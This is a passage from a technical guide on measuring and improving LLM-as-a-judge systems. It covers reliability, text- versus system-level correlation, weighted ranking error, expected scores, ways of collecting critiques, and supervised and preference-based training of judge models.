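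The usual measure is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between runs. Suppose the true scores of a set of close answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and repeated scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.6. The variances are 0.25 and 0.36, so reliability is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.36), or 0.41. Averaging four runs divides the 0.36 by four, which raises reliability to 0.74.

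If the same judge grades answers ranging from terrible to excellent, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 3, its reliability with a single run is 9/(9 + 0.36), or 0.96. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that reliability statistics can describe the set of answers while appearing to describe the judge. A developer who wants to know whether a judge can separate close answers has to measure its reliability on close answers.

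A judge's scores can also be reliable without being accurate. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models marked 2,377 student essays at least three times each. One or two runs were enough to make most of a judge's scores repeatable, but averaging more runs did not bring the scores closer to human accuracy. Judges whose rankings agreed about equally well with human rankings still differed in harshness by up to 219 points out of 1,000. A harsh judge can rank answers well, but it will fail too many of them if nobody checks the pass mark against human scores.

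### Single answers and model averages

The figures that make judges look best are usually based on averages. Ke and colleagues tested judges on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark in which eight models answered the same 400 questions and people scored every answer. The table gives the Pearson correlations for two general judges.

| | Single answers (text level) | Model averages (system level) |
|---|---|---|
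| GPT-4, no reference | 0.523 | 0.997 |
| GPT-4, with reference | 0.629 | 0.995 |
| ChatGPT, no reference | 0.292 | 0.778 |
| ChatGPT, with reference | 0.443 | 0.955 |

At system level, each model's score is an average over 400 answers. If a judge's errors are independent, averaging makes them 20 times smaller, so they barely affect the ranking of the models.

Errors that cancel are one possible explanation. Another is that the judge recognises each model by its style and gives every answer that model's usual score. Such a judge would get a perfect system-level correlation without being able to tell a model's good answers from its bad ones. If differences between the models accounted for a quarter of the variation in people's scores, its text-level correlation would be about 0.5, the square root of a quarter. Nothing suggests that GPT-4 worked this way, but its text-level correlation of 0.523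 and system-level correlation of 0.997 don't rule it out. Comparing several answers from the same model would show whether it did.

The contrast is easier to see with Kendall's correlation, which is based on how many pairs a judge orders correctly. Eight models form 28 pairs. Without a reference, GPT-4's system-level correlation of 0.929 means that it put one pair of models in the wrong order, and ChatGPT's 0.643 means that it reversed five. At text level, GPT-4's correlation was 0.447, which, leaving ties aside, corresponds to ordering about 72% of the pairs of answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

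System-level correlation is the right measure for choosing between models, provided the models differ enough. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that the uncertainty from rerunning the judge was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models, so it recommends reading the ranking as a few broad tiers. Text-level correlation is the relevant measure for rewarding a model in training or picking the best of several answers, because the judge has to be right about each answer.

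Ties can make even the text-level figure misleading. Suppose people rank answer A above B and B above C, and a judge that can only accept or reject accepts A and B. It orders two of the three pairs correctly and ties the third. The simple version of Kendall's correlation divides by all three pairs and gives 0.67. The version that adjusts for ties divides by a smaller number and gives 0.82. Yet anyone using this judge to find the best answer would have to choose between A and B at random.

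Gondara and colleagues found this effect in their own data. Accept-or-reject was the best or second-best of their five formats under every judge by the adjusted version, but came last under two of the three judges by the simple version. Accept-or-reject left the top score tied for 77–78% of questions, compared with 40–47% on the 0–100 scale. They then trained small models on the answers each format had selected and found no reliable difference between the formats, although the experiment could have missed a modest one.

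### Weighing mistakes by their size

Confusing an excellent answer with a terrible one is much worse than swapping two that are nearly equal, but a plain count of wrongly ordered pairs treats both mistakes alike. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses the weighted pairwise ranking error, which gives worse mistakes more weight. The dataset contains 951 critiques of arguments in philosophy, AI safety and related subjects. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1. A judge rates the same critiques, and the measure compares the judge's ordering with the experts' for every pair of critiques of the same argument.

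If the judge agrees with the expert about which of two critiques is better, the error is 0. If it reverses their order, the error is the difference between the expert's two ratings, and if it calls a tie, the error is half that difference. For example, if the expert's ratings are 0.45 and 0.43, a reversal gives an error of 0.02 and a tie gives 0.01. Cooper and colleagues average these errors over the pairs for each argument, then over all the arguments.

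Suppose an expert rates three critiques 0.90, 0.45 and 0.43. One judge swaps the last two and another swaps the first two. Each reverses one pair out of three, so counting reversed pairs gives them the same score. The weighted error is 0.02/3, or about 0.007, for the first judge and 0.45/3, or 0.15, for the second.

Cooper and colleagues give two reasons for the weighting. Mistakes on close pairs matter less, and they are less certain to be mistakes because the expert's own ratings are noisy. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) supports the second reason with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a strength and derives the chance of winning a comparison from the difference in strength. The stronger answer should win about 52% of the time when the difference is 0.1 and 95% of the time when it is 3, so its loss is good evidence of an error by the judge only in the second case.

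We could instead measure how far the judge's ratings are from the expert's, but that rewards caution. Suppose every critique deserves either 0 or 1, and a judge can tell which in 80% of cases. If it answers 0 or 1, its average squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.2 or 0.8 instead, the error falls to 0.16, even though it is no better at telling good critiques from bad ones. Cooper and colleagues found that only a few of the leading models had a lower squared error than a judge that gave every critique the dataset's average rating. This kind of hedging doesn't affect ranking error.

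On 856 pairs, GPT-5 had the lowest weighted error, 0.080, compared with 0.146 for GPT-4o and 0.173 for random scoring. A random judge should misorder pairs that make up about half of the total distance, so the pairs GPT-5 misordered made up roughly 23% of it. On a subset of 52 critiques that several experts rated, ratings were compared with the average of the experts' revised ratings after discussion. The experts' first ratings had errors between 0.007 and 0.024, while GPT-5's error was 0.068. The subset was too small to determine the size of that gap, and the experts had an advantage because the average included their own revised ratings.

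A low weighted error shows that a judge avoids serious mistakes, but it doesn't directly measure granularity, because the close pairs that test granularity count least. A more direct method would group the pairs by the gap between their expert ratings and find the smallest gap at which the judge is right, say, 90% of the time. The experts' own precision limits how small a gap this method can test. Cooper and colleagues report that when raters disagreed by less than 0.3 in the middle of the scale, they sometimes found no concrete reason for the disagreement. The research group Epoch AI describes LMCA, a similar benchmark of rated arguments. Its developers estimate that the highest correlation a judge could reasonably reach is about 0.85, because experts don't fully agree with one another.

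### What helps without training the judge

The judge's probabilities contain some of the missing detail. Just before a language model prints a grade, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or number, but the printed grade shows only one of those options. The expected score is the average of all the grades on the scale weighted by their probabilities, or the sum of k × p(k), where p(k) is the probability of grade k.

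Suppose a judge gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to grades 6, 7 and 8 for one answer. The expected score is 6 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.1 = 6.8. For a second answer the probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, giving an expected score of 7.3. If the judge prints only its most likely grade, both answers get 7. If it instead samples a grade from these probabilities on each run, the average over many runs would approach the expected score.

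Girrbach and colleagues tested this on ten sets of paired answers and seven sets of single answers with known ratings. They broke ties between printed grades at random.

| Judge | Pairs right, printed grade | Pairs right, expected score | Correlation, printed grade | Correlation, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
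| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 0.53 | 0.29 |

For three of the judges, the expected score separated more pairs correctly but hardly changed the correlations. We would expect this if it mainly breaks ties, since moving an answer from 7 to 7.3 can decide a comparison but barely affects a correlation. The method failed with Qwen3 14B because the model's probabilities for the grades were a poor guide to quality. The same model did well, getting 78% of pairs right, when it was asked whether an answer was good and its probability of "yes" was used as the score. Developers therefore need to test the expected score on each judge, and they can use it only where they have access to the probabilities.

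Where they don't, they can average several runs, which reduces noise but, as Sunkavalli's essays show, leaves a judge's consistent errors in place.

Longer instructions seem to help less than one might expect. *Evaluating the Evaluator*, by Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, tested models from 2023 and 2024 on eight datasets with human ratings. When the prompt asked only for the quality of the answer, GPT-4 Turbo's grades had a correlation of 0.414 with the human ratings. Naming the criterion, such as "logicality", raised the correlation to 0.468, and adding a definition and a description of every grade raised it to 0.469. GPT-4 Turbo could apparently already interpret the common criteria fairly well. The full description helped some smaller models and made another worse. Averaged over the models, it also helped on two sets of short stories, where criteria such as surprise are perhaps less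 familiar.

Changing what the judge has to check can make a much larger difference. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied explanations of why a rule system had refused a request. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a home, and either was enough to disqualify them. The model's explanation mentioned only the assets. It was true, but a family that acted on it would be refused again because of the home.

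Three judges rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5 on three questions: whether the reasons were true, whether changing exactly the facts mentioned would get the request approved, and how good the explanation was overall. On the first question, they gave 84–89% of the explanations a 4 or 5. Arunkumar V could check the ratings exactly because a program can apply the rules and test whether any change to the facts mentioned would reverse the refusal. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a useful explanation gets a higher rating than a useless one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

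| Judge | Are the reasons true? | Would acting on it work? | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The judges' high marks for truth hid a difference that two of them could detect almost perfectly when asked about it. So scores may bunch at the top because of the question rather than the judge. The overall quality ratings did well partly because they came right after the question about acting on the explanation. When GPT-6 Luna rated quality in a separate prompt, its figure dropped from 0.94 to 0.89 on the same explanations. Qwen3.8-27B did worse on the precise question than on the general one, so a precise question helps only a judge that can answer it. Someone also has to know what to ask, which is easier for a housing application than for an essay.

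The last method corrects a judge's scores without changing the judge. *Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2025) converts the judge's written critique into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. It adds the judge's score to the list and fits a regression that predicts the human score as a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. The method learns only the weights and the constant, so about 86 human scores were enough to improve on the original judge in one test.

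The drop in error can overstate the improvement. On summaries that people had rated from 1 to 7, the regression cut the squared error of Prometheus, a small fine-tuned judge, from 6.35 to 2.63. But its Pearson correlation with people rose only from 0.317 to 0.323, and both rank correlations fell. The new error and Pearson correlation imply that giving every summary the average human score would have produced an error of about 2.9. Most of the gain therefore came from learning where people's scores usually lie, which corrects a harsh or generous judge but doesn't make it finer. On a second dataset, of helpfulness ratings, the correlations did improve, with Prometheus's rising from 0.197 to 0.295.

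Sahoo and colleagues had the judge grade each answer separately, then used a regression on the difference between the two critiques to predict which answer was better. On pairs in which one answer was fluent but contained a serious planted error, accuracy rose from 65% to 78% for Prometheus and from 62% to 80% for Llama 3.1 8B. On another set of pairs, ranked by GPT-4, accuracy improved for Prometheus but not for Llama. Where the method works, the critiques must contain information about quality that the judge's own scores leave out. But the regression can't correct the score for a fault that is missing from the critique.

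## Collecting a small set of good critiques

To teach a judge to name faults that it now overlooks, a developer needs critiques that name them. The developer must decide who writes the critiques, what the writers may see, how to remove the bad ones and how many to collect. Cost limits who can write them. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, paid about 29 cents in model fees for each critique, while an earlier project had paid people $8.

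### Critiques written by people

The earlier project was Shepherd, a small model trained to criticise other models' answers. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) took many of its training critiques from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and from 16 Reddit forums, such as AskDocs and AskHistorians. They treated a post as the question, a top-level comment as the answer and the replies to that comment as possible critiques.

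Most replies on such sites are jokes or further questions, so the team had to filter them. They looked for phrases such as "incorrect" or "beg to differ", and for answers that were edited by their writers after the reply appeared. If a reply called an answer wrong, it also needed more votes than the answer. Edits are a better sign of a good critique than votes, because an edit suggests that the reply persuaded the person it criticised, while votes partly measure popularity. One reply that passed the filters asked someone to kill Internet Explorer, but it also correctly objected that a later version of the browser would support a certain feature.

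The $8 critiques came from annotators the team hired to review summaries and answers to reasoning questions. Each annotator saw a correct answer beside the one under review. One noticed that a recipe for modelling clay listed "baking power", probably a typo for baking powder, instead of baking soda. After checks, 1,317 examples remained. Wang, Yu and colleagues describe the annotators as experts, but the stated requirements were native English, strong writing skills and at least a high-school education, so the correct answer supplied much of the expertise. The forum critiques were more varied and informative, though informal, but adding the annotators' critiques still improved the model.

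A company with a narrow product can instead get critiques from the one person whose opinion matters most. Hamel Husain's guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, based on work with more than 30 companies, recommends a "principal domain expert", such as a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. The expert marks each output pass or fail and writes a critique that a new employee could understand. Husain starts with about 30 examples and continues until no new kinds of failure appear.

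Husain used this method at Honeycomb, a software company whose assistant turns plain-English requests into database queries. One user asked for the slowest "trace", the record of a single request's path through a computer system. The assistant's query looked for the longest duration but didn't group the data by trace. Honeycomb's expert, Phillip Carter, failed it, explaining that it would show how the longest duration changed over time, not which trace was slowest. Husain put critiques like this one into a general judge's prompt, compared its verdicts with Carter's and revised the prompt. After three rounds, the judge and Carter agreed more than 90% of the time. Carter also realised from reading the judge's critiques that he had been inconsistent about some borderline cases.

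Husain prefers not to fine-tune judges, but his advice about critiques also applies to training data. His pass/fail verdicts are less suitable for a judge that has to separate close answers, because an expert who passes two answers doesn't record which was better. He distrusts five-point scales because he thinks nobody can say what separates a 3 from a 4. Atla, a company that develops judges, reports that users in more than 100 interviews preferred scores because they show how good an answer is. A developer could address both concerns by asking the expert to explain in the critique why an answer got a 3 and what would have earned it a 4.

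Relying on one expert avoids disagreements between annotators but puts that person's blind spots into every example. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that judges fine-tuned on human evaluations inherit the annotators' biases and inconsistencies, and that people may struggle to assess long or complex answers accurately.

### Critiques drafted by a stronger model

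A judge trained on a stronger model's critiques copies that model's mistakes as well as its sound judgments. Supervised fine-tuning makes every word of a training critique more likely, including any invented objections. Random mistakes do limited harm, since other examples contradict them. But if the stronger model habitually praises long answers, thousands of critiques will contain the same mistake, and the new judge will learn to favor long answers too. Lan and colleagues warn that training may even amplify such flaws.

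People can correct some of these mistakes without writing every critique themselves. In *Digital Socrates*, Gu, Tafjord and Clark (2023) had GPT-4 criticise models' explanations of their answers to multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. Each critique named the explanation's most serious flaw, put it into one of eight categories, suggested a correction and gave a score from 0 to 5. Crowd workers rated some of the critiques, and two of the authors rated others and rewrote the bad ones.

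The team then trained a judge on the critiques, starting with the least carefully checked. They used 2,032 that nobody had checked, then 1,640 that crowd workers had rated as good, and finally two passes over 198 from the experts. Only about 5% of the critiques therefore needed an expert's time. The team let at most half of the critiques report no flaw, since a judge trained mostly on favorable critiques may learn to approve every answer.

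### Grading with a reference and then hiding it

Ke and colleagues used people at an earlier stage, to check the reference answers GPT-4 would use for grading. In their method, Eval-Instruct, ten models of varying ability answered questions from ten kinds of task, including mathematics, writing and role play. The team checked GPT-4's answers by hand, corrected them where necessary and used them as references. GPT-4 then graded the models' answers using these references, producing 12,102 scored critiques.

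These critiques covered only pointwise grading with a reference, so GPT-4 rewrote them for other uses. For pairwise comparisons, it read two answers to the same question with their critiques and had to include the important details in its comparison. If the two scores were far apart, its verdict had to match them unless a critique contained an obvious error. If they were close, it could disagree with the scores but had to explain why. This matters for granularity because GPT-4 reconsiders the pairs that its scores separate least reliably.

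GPT-4 rewrote the critique for use without a reference, removing every mention of the reference but keeping the details that had come from it. The prompt included an instruction not to "make the readers feel the presence of the reference answer". GPT-4 could correct an important error in the critique, but could change the score only if the error had seriously affected the score.

Pairwise comparison without a reference requires both rewrites, and Ke and colleagues did them in both orders. On one path, GPT-4 compared the answers and then hid the reference, and on the other it reversed these steps. If the two paths gave different verdicts, the team dropped the pair, which removed 7.7% of the data. Otherwise, they added both critiques to the training set.

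Agreement between the paths is only modest evidence of quality. Both start from the same GPT-4 critiques, so a mistake in one of those can easily survive on both paths, and the filter compares only verdicts. When Ke and colleagues trained a judge without this filter, its agreement with people fell by 1.4 percentage points on comparisons without a reference and by 4.4 points on comparisons with one. Yet the filter had removed data only for comparisons without a reference. A single model learned both tasks, so bad examples of one may have harmed the other, but the larger drop could also be ordinary variation between training runs.

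#### Why a hidden reference helps

A grader with a reference answer can compare two texts instead of having to work out what a good answer would contain. If an answer about a drug leaves out a warning for pregnant women, GPT-4 without a reference might write only that the answer could be more detailed. Given a reference that includes the warning, it can name what is missing, and its critique remains true and specific when the reference is removed.

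Lan and colleagues tested the effect of such help on 1,280 answers. Four small models wrote critiques and then revised the answers, and a reward model, which is trained to rate quality numerically, scored the revisions. The original answers averaged −0.11. Revisions averaged −0.005 when the critic had no help, and 0.085 when it had a description of the task, a list of criteria and a reference. Without the reference, the average fell to 0.029, so the reference accounted for more than half of the benefit of the help. However, the same model wrote the critique and the revision, so it may have copied parts of the reference into the revised answer.

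Hiding the reference may also leave the new judge without the knowledge it needs to detect some of the faults named in the training critiques. It can still learn to spot faults visible in the answer, such as the cheerful ending of the paragraph about loneliness. But if the critiques keep correcting dates that the judge doesn't know, it may learn to correct dates whether or not they are wrong. Ke and colleagues found that their judge's critiques made ChatGPT's answers worse in logic and mathematics, where the critiques often misled ChatGPT about the reasoning.

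Another option is to have the judge write its own reference answer before it criticises the one it is given. Lan and colleagues trained their judge to do this for most tasks, but not for mathematics and programming, where they found that the reference made the critiques less varied. GPT-4 rated the judge's critiques 5.71 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.21 for a version trained without the reference. This method will help least with questions that are too hard for the judge, because it has to be able to write a good answer itself.

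### Merging several models' lists of flaws

Lan and colleagues' main method, MultiCritique, reduces copied mistakes by combining critiques from four models: GPT-4, Claude-1-instant, Qwen-1.5-72B and InternLM2-20B. Each model went through an answer sentence by sentence and recorded each flaw separately, with its location, a description, the criterion it violated, its severity and a suggested correction. The team could therefore keep a good objection and throw out a bad one from the same critique.

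GPT-4 read all four lists and gave each entry one of seven labels, each worth 0 to 5 penalty points. An objection to a faultless sentence got 5 points, a wrong description or a harmful suggestion got 4, the wrong criterion got 2, the wrong severity or a useless suggestion got 1, and a correct and helpful entry got 0. GPT-4 then merged the good entries, fixed or dropped the others, and added a summary and a score from 1 to 10.

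Merging should help most with faults that a single model would miss. If each of four models found 40% of the faults in an answer, and their misses were independent, the combined list would contain 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%, of the faults. In practice, models often miss the same faults, so the gain is smaller. The combined list also contains every model's false alarms, so the labels are necessary. Lan and colleagues didn't let the models discuss their critiques, because in early trials the models were easily swayed by one another's opinions, including wrong ones.

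The measured gain from merging was small. GPT-4 rated the critiques of a judge trained on merged lists 5.17 on average, compared with 5.07 for one trained on GPT-4's lists alone. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores was 0.597 with merged lists and 0.585 with GPT-4's. A judge trained on lists from InternLM2-20B, the weakest of the four models, was further behind, with a rating of 4.84 and a correlation of 0.547. The choice of model therefore mattered more than merging did, at least when GPT-4 was one of the options. GPT-4 also labelled and merged the entries, so its habitual mistakes could remain in the merged lists.

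Another weakness of the penalty points is that they measure only precision. None of the seven labels covers a fault that a critique missed, so an empty list would get a perfect total of 0. This mattered when Lan and colleagues used the totals to choose the better of two critiques for a second stage of training. They added a check in which four small models each revised the answer eight times with each critique. They kept a pair only if the critique with fewer penalty points also led to better revisions, which left 19,700 pairs.

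The second stage raised GPT-4's average rating of the judge's critiques from 5.71 to 6.07 with the check, but lowered it to 4.84 without the check. This is plausibly because penalty points alone favour critiques with little content, whereas a critique that misses a serious fault gives a revising model nothing to fix.

### Writing critiques for known verdicts

Large collections of human preferences and scores already exist, but most lack useful critiques. To train Selene Mini, a judge with 8 billion parameters, Atla gathered 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets of this kind (*Atla Selene Mini*, 2025). For each example, a model wrote one critique arguing for the recorded verdict and another arguing for a wrong one. The judge then learned to favour the first through a form of direct preference optimisation.

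In one example, an author asked for a funny note to readers of a comic mystery novel, and the answer contained no jokes. The critique for the recorded score of 1 out of 5 pointed out the lack of humour and anecdotes, while the one for the wrong score, 3, praised the note's light-hearted tone. This contrast teaches the judge not to approve an obvious failure, but it doesn't teach fine grading. For scored answers, the wrong score was always at least two points from the right one, so the judge never practised choosing between a 3 and a 4.

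The team excluded older datasets because weaker models had often generated them. They also used a reward model to remove low-quality examples from four of the largest datasets, and a prompted model to check whether each critique supported its verdict. Critiques meant to support the recorded verdict failed to do so in 0.8% of cases, while those meant to support the wrong verdict failed in 23.7%. The second rate is probably higher because it is hard to argue that a bad answer is good. The team removed only the failed critiques that were meant to support the recorded verdict.

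To test the reward model, the team trained judges on equal-sized samples from a single dataset, such as 20,000 examples picked at random and 20,000 picked by the reward model. Filtering clearly helped with some datasets and made less difference with others, so the team decided for each dataset whether to filter and how strictly. These experiments tested the choice of examples, so they don't show how much the written critiques contributed. Selene Mini averaged 0.753 over 11 benchmarks, compared with 0.653 for the model it was built from.

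A critique that passes the consistency check can still contain an invented fault, because the model that wrote it was given a verdict to defend, which could lead it to invent one. Pisupati and colleagues suggest using human labels of critiques, such as their own, to train a second judge that grades critiques directly. A developer could then use this judge to filter far more critiques than people could read.

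### How many critiques are enough

One of the smallest recent training sets contains no critiques. Wang and Lee (2026), in *More Human, More Efficient*, fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters to grade answers about the Singapore Prison Service. They wrote 97 questions based on its website and had seven small models answer each one. Human annotators gave each of the 679 answers two sets of scores, from −2 to 2, on six criteria such as accuracy and clarity. The fine-tuned model learned to output six scores without explanation.

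The trained judge's agreement with the annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.58, compared with 0.25 for GPT-5 mini, the best general judge in the comparison. But the 0.58 is probably too high, because Wang and Lee separated the training and test examples only after enlarging their data by rewording the instructions, reordering the parts of the prompt and hiding random words. Near-copies of the same answer could therefore appear in both sets. Judges trained without these variants reached about 0.44 at best, which is a fairer estimate and still well above GPT-5 mini. The study suggests that a few hundred scored answers can teach a small model how particular people use a particular scale, but it offers no evidence about critiques.

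The table compares this set with the others. It also includes Auto-J, Feedback-Collection and UltraFeedback, three collections of GPT-4 critiques that Lan and colleagues compared with their own.

| Dataset | Who wrote the critiques | Form | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husain's starting set | One expert | Pass or fail, with a critique | About 30 |
| Singapore Prison Service answers | No critiques; people gave scores | Six scores | 679 answers, scored twice |
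| Shepherd, annotators' part | Hired annotators | Critique of one answer | 1,317 |
| Digital Socrates | GPT-4, with partial human checking | Main flaw, suggestions, score | 3,870 |
| Auto-J | GPT-4 | Critique with verdict | 4,400 |
| MultiCritique, first stage | Four models, merged by GPT-4 | List of flaws, summary, score | 32,100 |
| Eval-Instruct | GPT-4, with human-checked references | Scores and comparisons, with and without references | 35,815, from 12,102 graded answers |
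| Feedback-Collection | GPT-4 | Critique with criteria, reference and score | 100,000 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Critique with score | 257,000 |
| Selene Mini | A model arguing for set verdicts | Right and wrong judgments | 577,000 |

Training on more critiques doesn't necessarily make a model a better judge. Lan and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on four of these datasets and had GPT-4 rate the resulting critiques. The average rating was 5.71 with MultiCritique, 4.42 with UltraFeedback, 3.56 with Auto-J and 2.54 with Feedback-Collection. The model had scored 3.73 before this training, so Auto-J and Feedback-Collection made its critiques worse by this measure.

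MultiCritique has an eighth as many examples as UltraFeedback, but they are much longer because they include task descriptions, criteria and references. It contains 531 million tokens (words or word fragments), compared with UltraFeedback's 227 million. The better judge therefore learned from fewer critiques but more than twice as much text. Lan and colleagues found that gains levelled off beyond about 12,000 examples. That figure comes from one small model and from critics that were strong in early 2024, so it may not hold for newer models.

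How small the set can be depends on what the judge has to learn from it. A few dozen critiques can show a capable general judge what one organisation considers acceptable. A few thousand seem to be enough to teach a model how to write critiques before it moves on to other training. DeepCritic, a judge of mathematical solutions, started with 4,500. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) likewise describes a small judge that learned from a stronger model's critiques before reinforcement learning. Without that step, it produced malformed output, such as repeated labels. Judges for many kinds of task have mostly used tens of thousands of examples or more.

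It is unclear how many model-written critiques one expert critique is worth. At the prices Lan and colleagues quote, $8 buys about 28 model-written critiques. An expert is most likely to be worth the extra cost where the stronger model keeps making the same mistake, because 28 more of its critiques would repeat that mistake.

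## Training the judge

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a number called the loss or raise one called the reward. What a judge learns from its critiques depends on what that number measures. One example from mathematics can illustrate the main methods.

*DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge to identify the first wrong step in a step-by-step solution. One problem asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. The solution lets x be the first integer and sets the sum, 4x + 12, equal to y². Its second step concludes that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4, which the paper labels as the error. Before training, the model (Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) approved this step in two sentences. After training, it worked through the algebra, wrote that y only has to be even, and identified step 2 as the first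 error.

### Imitating written critiques

For supervised fine-tuning on a written judgment, let x be the problem and its solution, c₁ to cₙ the tokens of the critique c, and v the verdict, here the single token "2". The loss is

L = −log p(c₁ | x) − log p(c₂ | x, c₁) − … − log p(cₙ | x, c₁ … cₙ₋₁) − log p(v | x, c)

Each p is the probability the judge assigns to the next token of the written judgment, given all the text before it. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and one with a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01, so lowering the loss makes the whole judgment more likely.

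The last term shows why the critique comes before the verdict. A language model writes from left to right, so it can base its verdict on the critique only in this order. If it gives the verdict first, it can only use the critique to justify that verdict.

This order makes the verdict a tiny part of the loss. If the critique has 400 tokens, the verdict is one of 401 terms. Raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the total loss by 0.68, but so does lowering the loss on each critique token by 0.0017. Many of those tokens only affect the phrasing, and their loss never reaches zero because a critique can be phrased well in many ways. The judge may therefore learn a reviewer's style much faster than it learns to reach the right verdict.

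Imitation can still help a weak judge a great deal. Yang and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write 4,500 critiques. Its first critiques often repeated the solution's reasoning and agreed with it, so they had the model check each step again, either by a different method or by looking for faults in its first critique, and then merge the two critiques. They kept a solution only if the second round's verdicts matched the human labels on every step. In the critiques they kept, the second round had corrected 14% of the first verdicts on wrong steps and 3% of those on right steps.

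Training on these critiques raised the small judge's F1 from 34.1 to 54.1, close to the 54.6 scored by the model that wrote them. F1 here combines the share of flawed solutions in which the judge finds the first error with the share of correct solutions it approves, and a judge that approves everything scores 0.

Developers can also give the verdict a loss of its own. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, generated eight judgments for each example, kept those with the right verdict, and trained their judge on them with an additional margin loss:

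L = max(0, γ − log p(right verdict | x, c) + log p(wrong verdict | x, c))

This loss reaches zero only when the log-probability of the right verdict exceeds that of the wrong one by γ. Zhang and colleagues set γ to 10, so the right verdict has to be about 22,000 times as likely as the wrong one. The judge's average over four benchmarks rose from 69.9 to 72.1, but about two-thirds of the gain came from one benchmark. Two other versions of the extra loss changed the average very little.

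Such a large margin could make the judge's grades coarser. Girrbach and colleagues' expected score relies on the probabilities of neighbouring grades, and a loss that pushes nearly all the probability onto one grade would remove that information.

### Learning from good and bad judgments

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs a bad judgment, b, of the same item as well as a good one, g. Its loss is

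L = −log σ(β × [log(p(g | x) / p₀(g | x)) − log(p(b | x) / p₀(b | x))])

Here p is the probability under the judge being trained, and p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of g and halves that of b, the loss falls to 0.63. A smaller β lets the judge move further from the starting model.

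In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters on 680,000 pairs of three kinds. For the critique pairs, 70% of the total, a teacher model (Llama 3.1 70B) wrote 20 judgments of each item. Judgments with the right verdict counted as good and the rest as bad. For the even-integer solution, for example, a critique ending in "2" would be good and one approving every step would be bad.

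Another 15% were verdict pairs, which contain the same judgments without the critiques. They address the swamping problem directly, since the verdict is all the judge can learn from them. The remaining 15% were deduction pairs, in which the judge had to reconstruct an answer from the question and a correct judgment of that answer. The original answer was the good example and a weaker model's reconstruction was the bad one. This task is meant to teach the judge what kind of answer deserves a given critique.

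The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the terms for the good and bad judgments, so it can fall even while the good judgment becomes less likely, as long as the bad one becomes less likely faster. Wang, Xu and colleagues therefore added the supervised loss on the good judgment, divided by the length of the text.

They tested the 8-billion-parameter judge with parts of the method removed.

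| Training | Pairwise accuracy | Correlation for single scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 0.55 |
| Supervised loss only | 73.2% | 0.66 |
| Without verdict pairs | 76.3% | 0.68 |
| Without deduction pairs | 80.3% | 0.70 |
| Full method | 80.9% | 0.68 |

The verdict pairs added more than four points to pairwise accuracy, as we'd expect if long critiques had been diluting the verdict, but they didn't improve the correlation with trusted scores. Most of the gain in correlation came from imitation alone, and the deduction pairs slightly reduced it. A method that makes a judge better at picking winners may therefore do little to improve its scores.

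The 70-billion-parameter judge scored 93 for precision and 71 for recall on Sun and colleagues' MetaCritique, with GPT-4's critiques as the reference. Human critiques scored 83 and 61. So the judge's critiques were mostly true, even though the training had sorted critiques only by their verdicts.

### Adding a numerical score

A judge that writes its score as text can use only the grades on its scale. A scoring head, a small extra layer, avoids this limit by turning the model's internal state into a single number, such as 3.27. Ordinary reward models have a scoring head but write no critique. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2024) describe Critic-RM, which does both. They expected a model to score answers better if it learned to write critiques and predict scores together.

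*MM-RLHF* (2025), which applies a similar idea to models that handle images as well as text, gives the combined loss in its simplest form:

L = L(critique) + L(score)

The critique loss is the supervised loss described earlier. When the data are preferences between two answers, the usual scoring loss is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the better answer and r₂ is the score of the worse one. Suppose the judge reads a correct solution to the even-integer problem and the flawed one, each with its critique, and scores them 2.0 and 1.0. The loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69. Ties become rare because the score can take almost any value, but extra decimal places don't make it more accurate.

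*MM-RLHF* trains the scoring head on trusted critiques instead of the model's own, so that mistakes in the model's early critiques don't disrupt training. In use, the scoring head has to rely on the model's own critiques, which may be worse than any in its training data.

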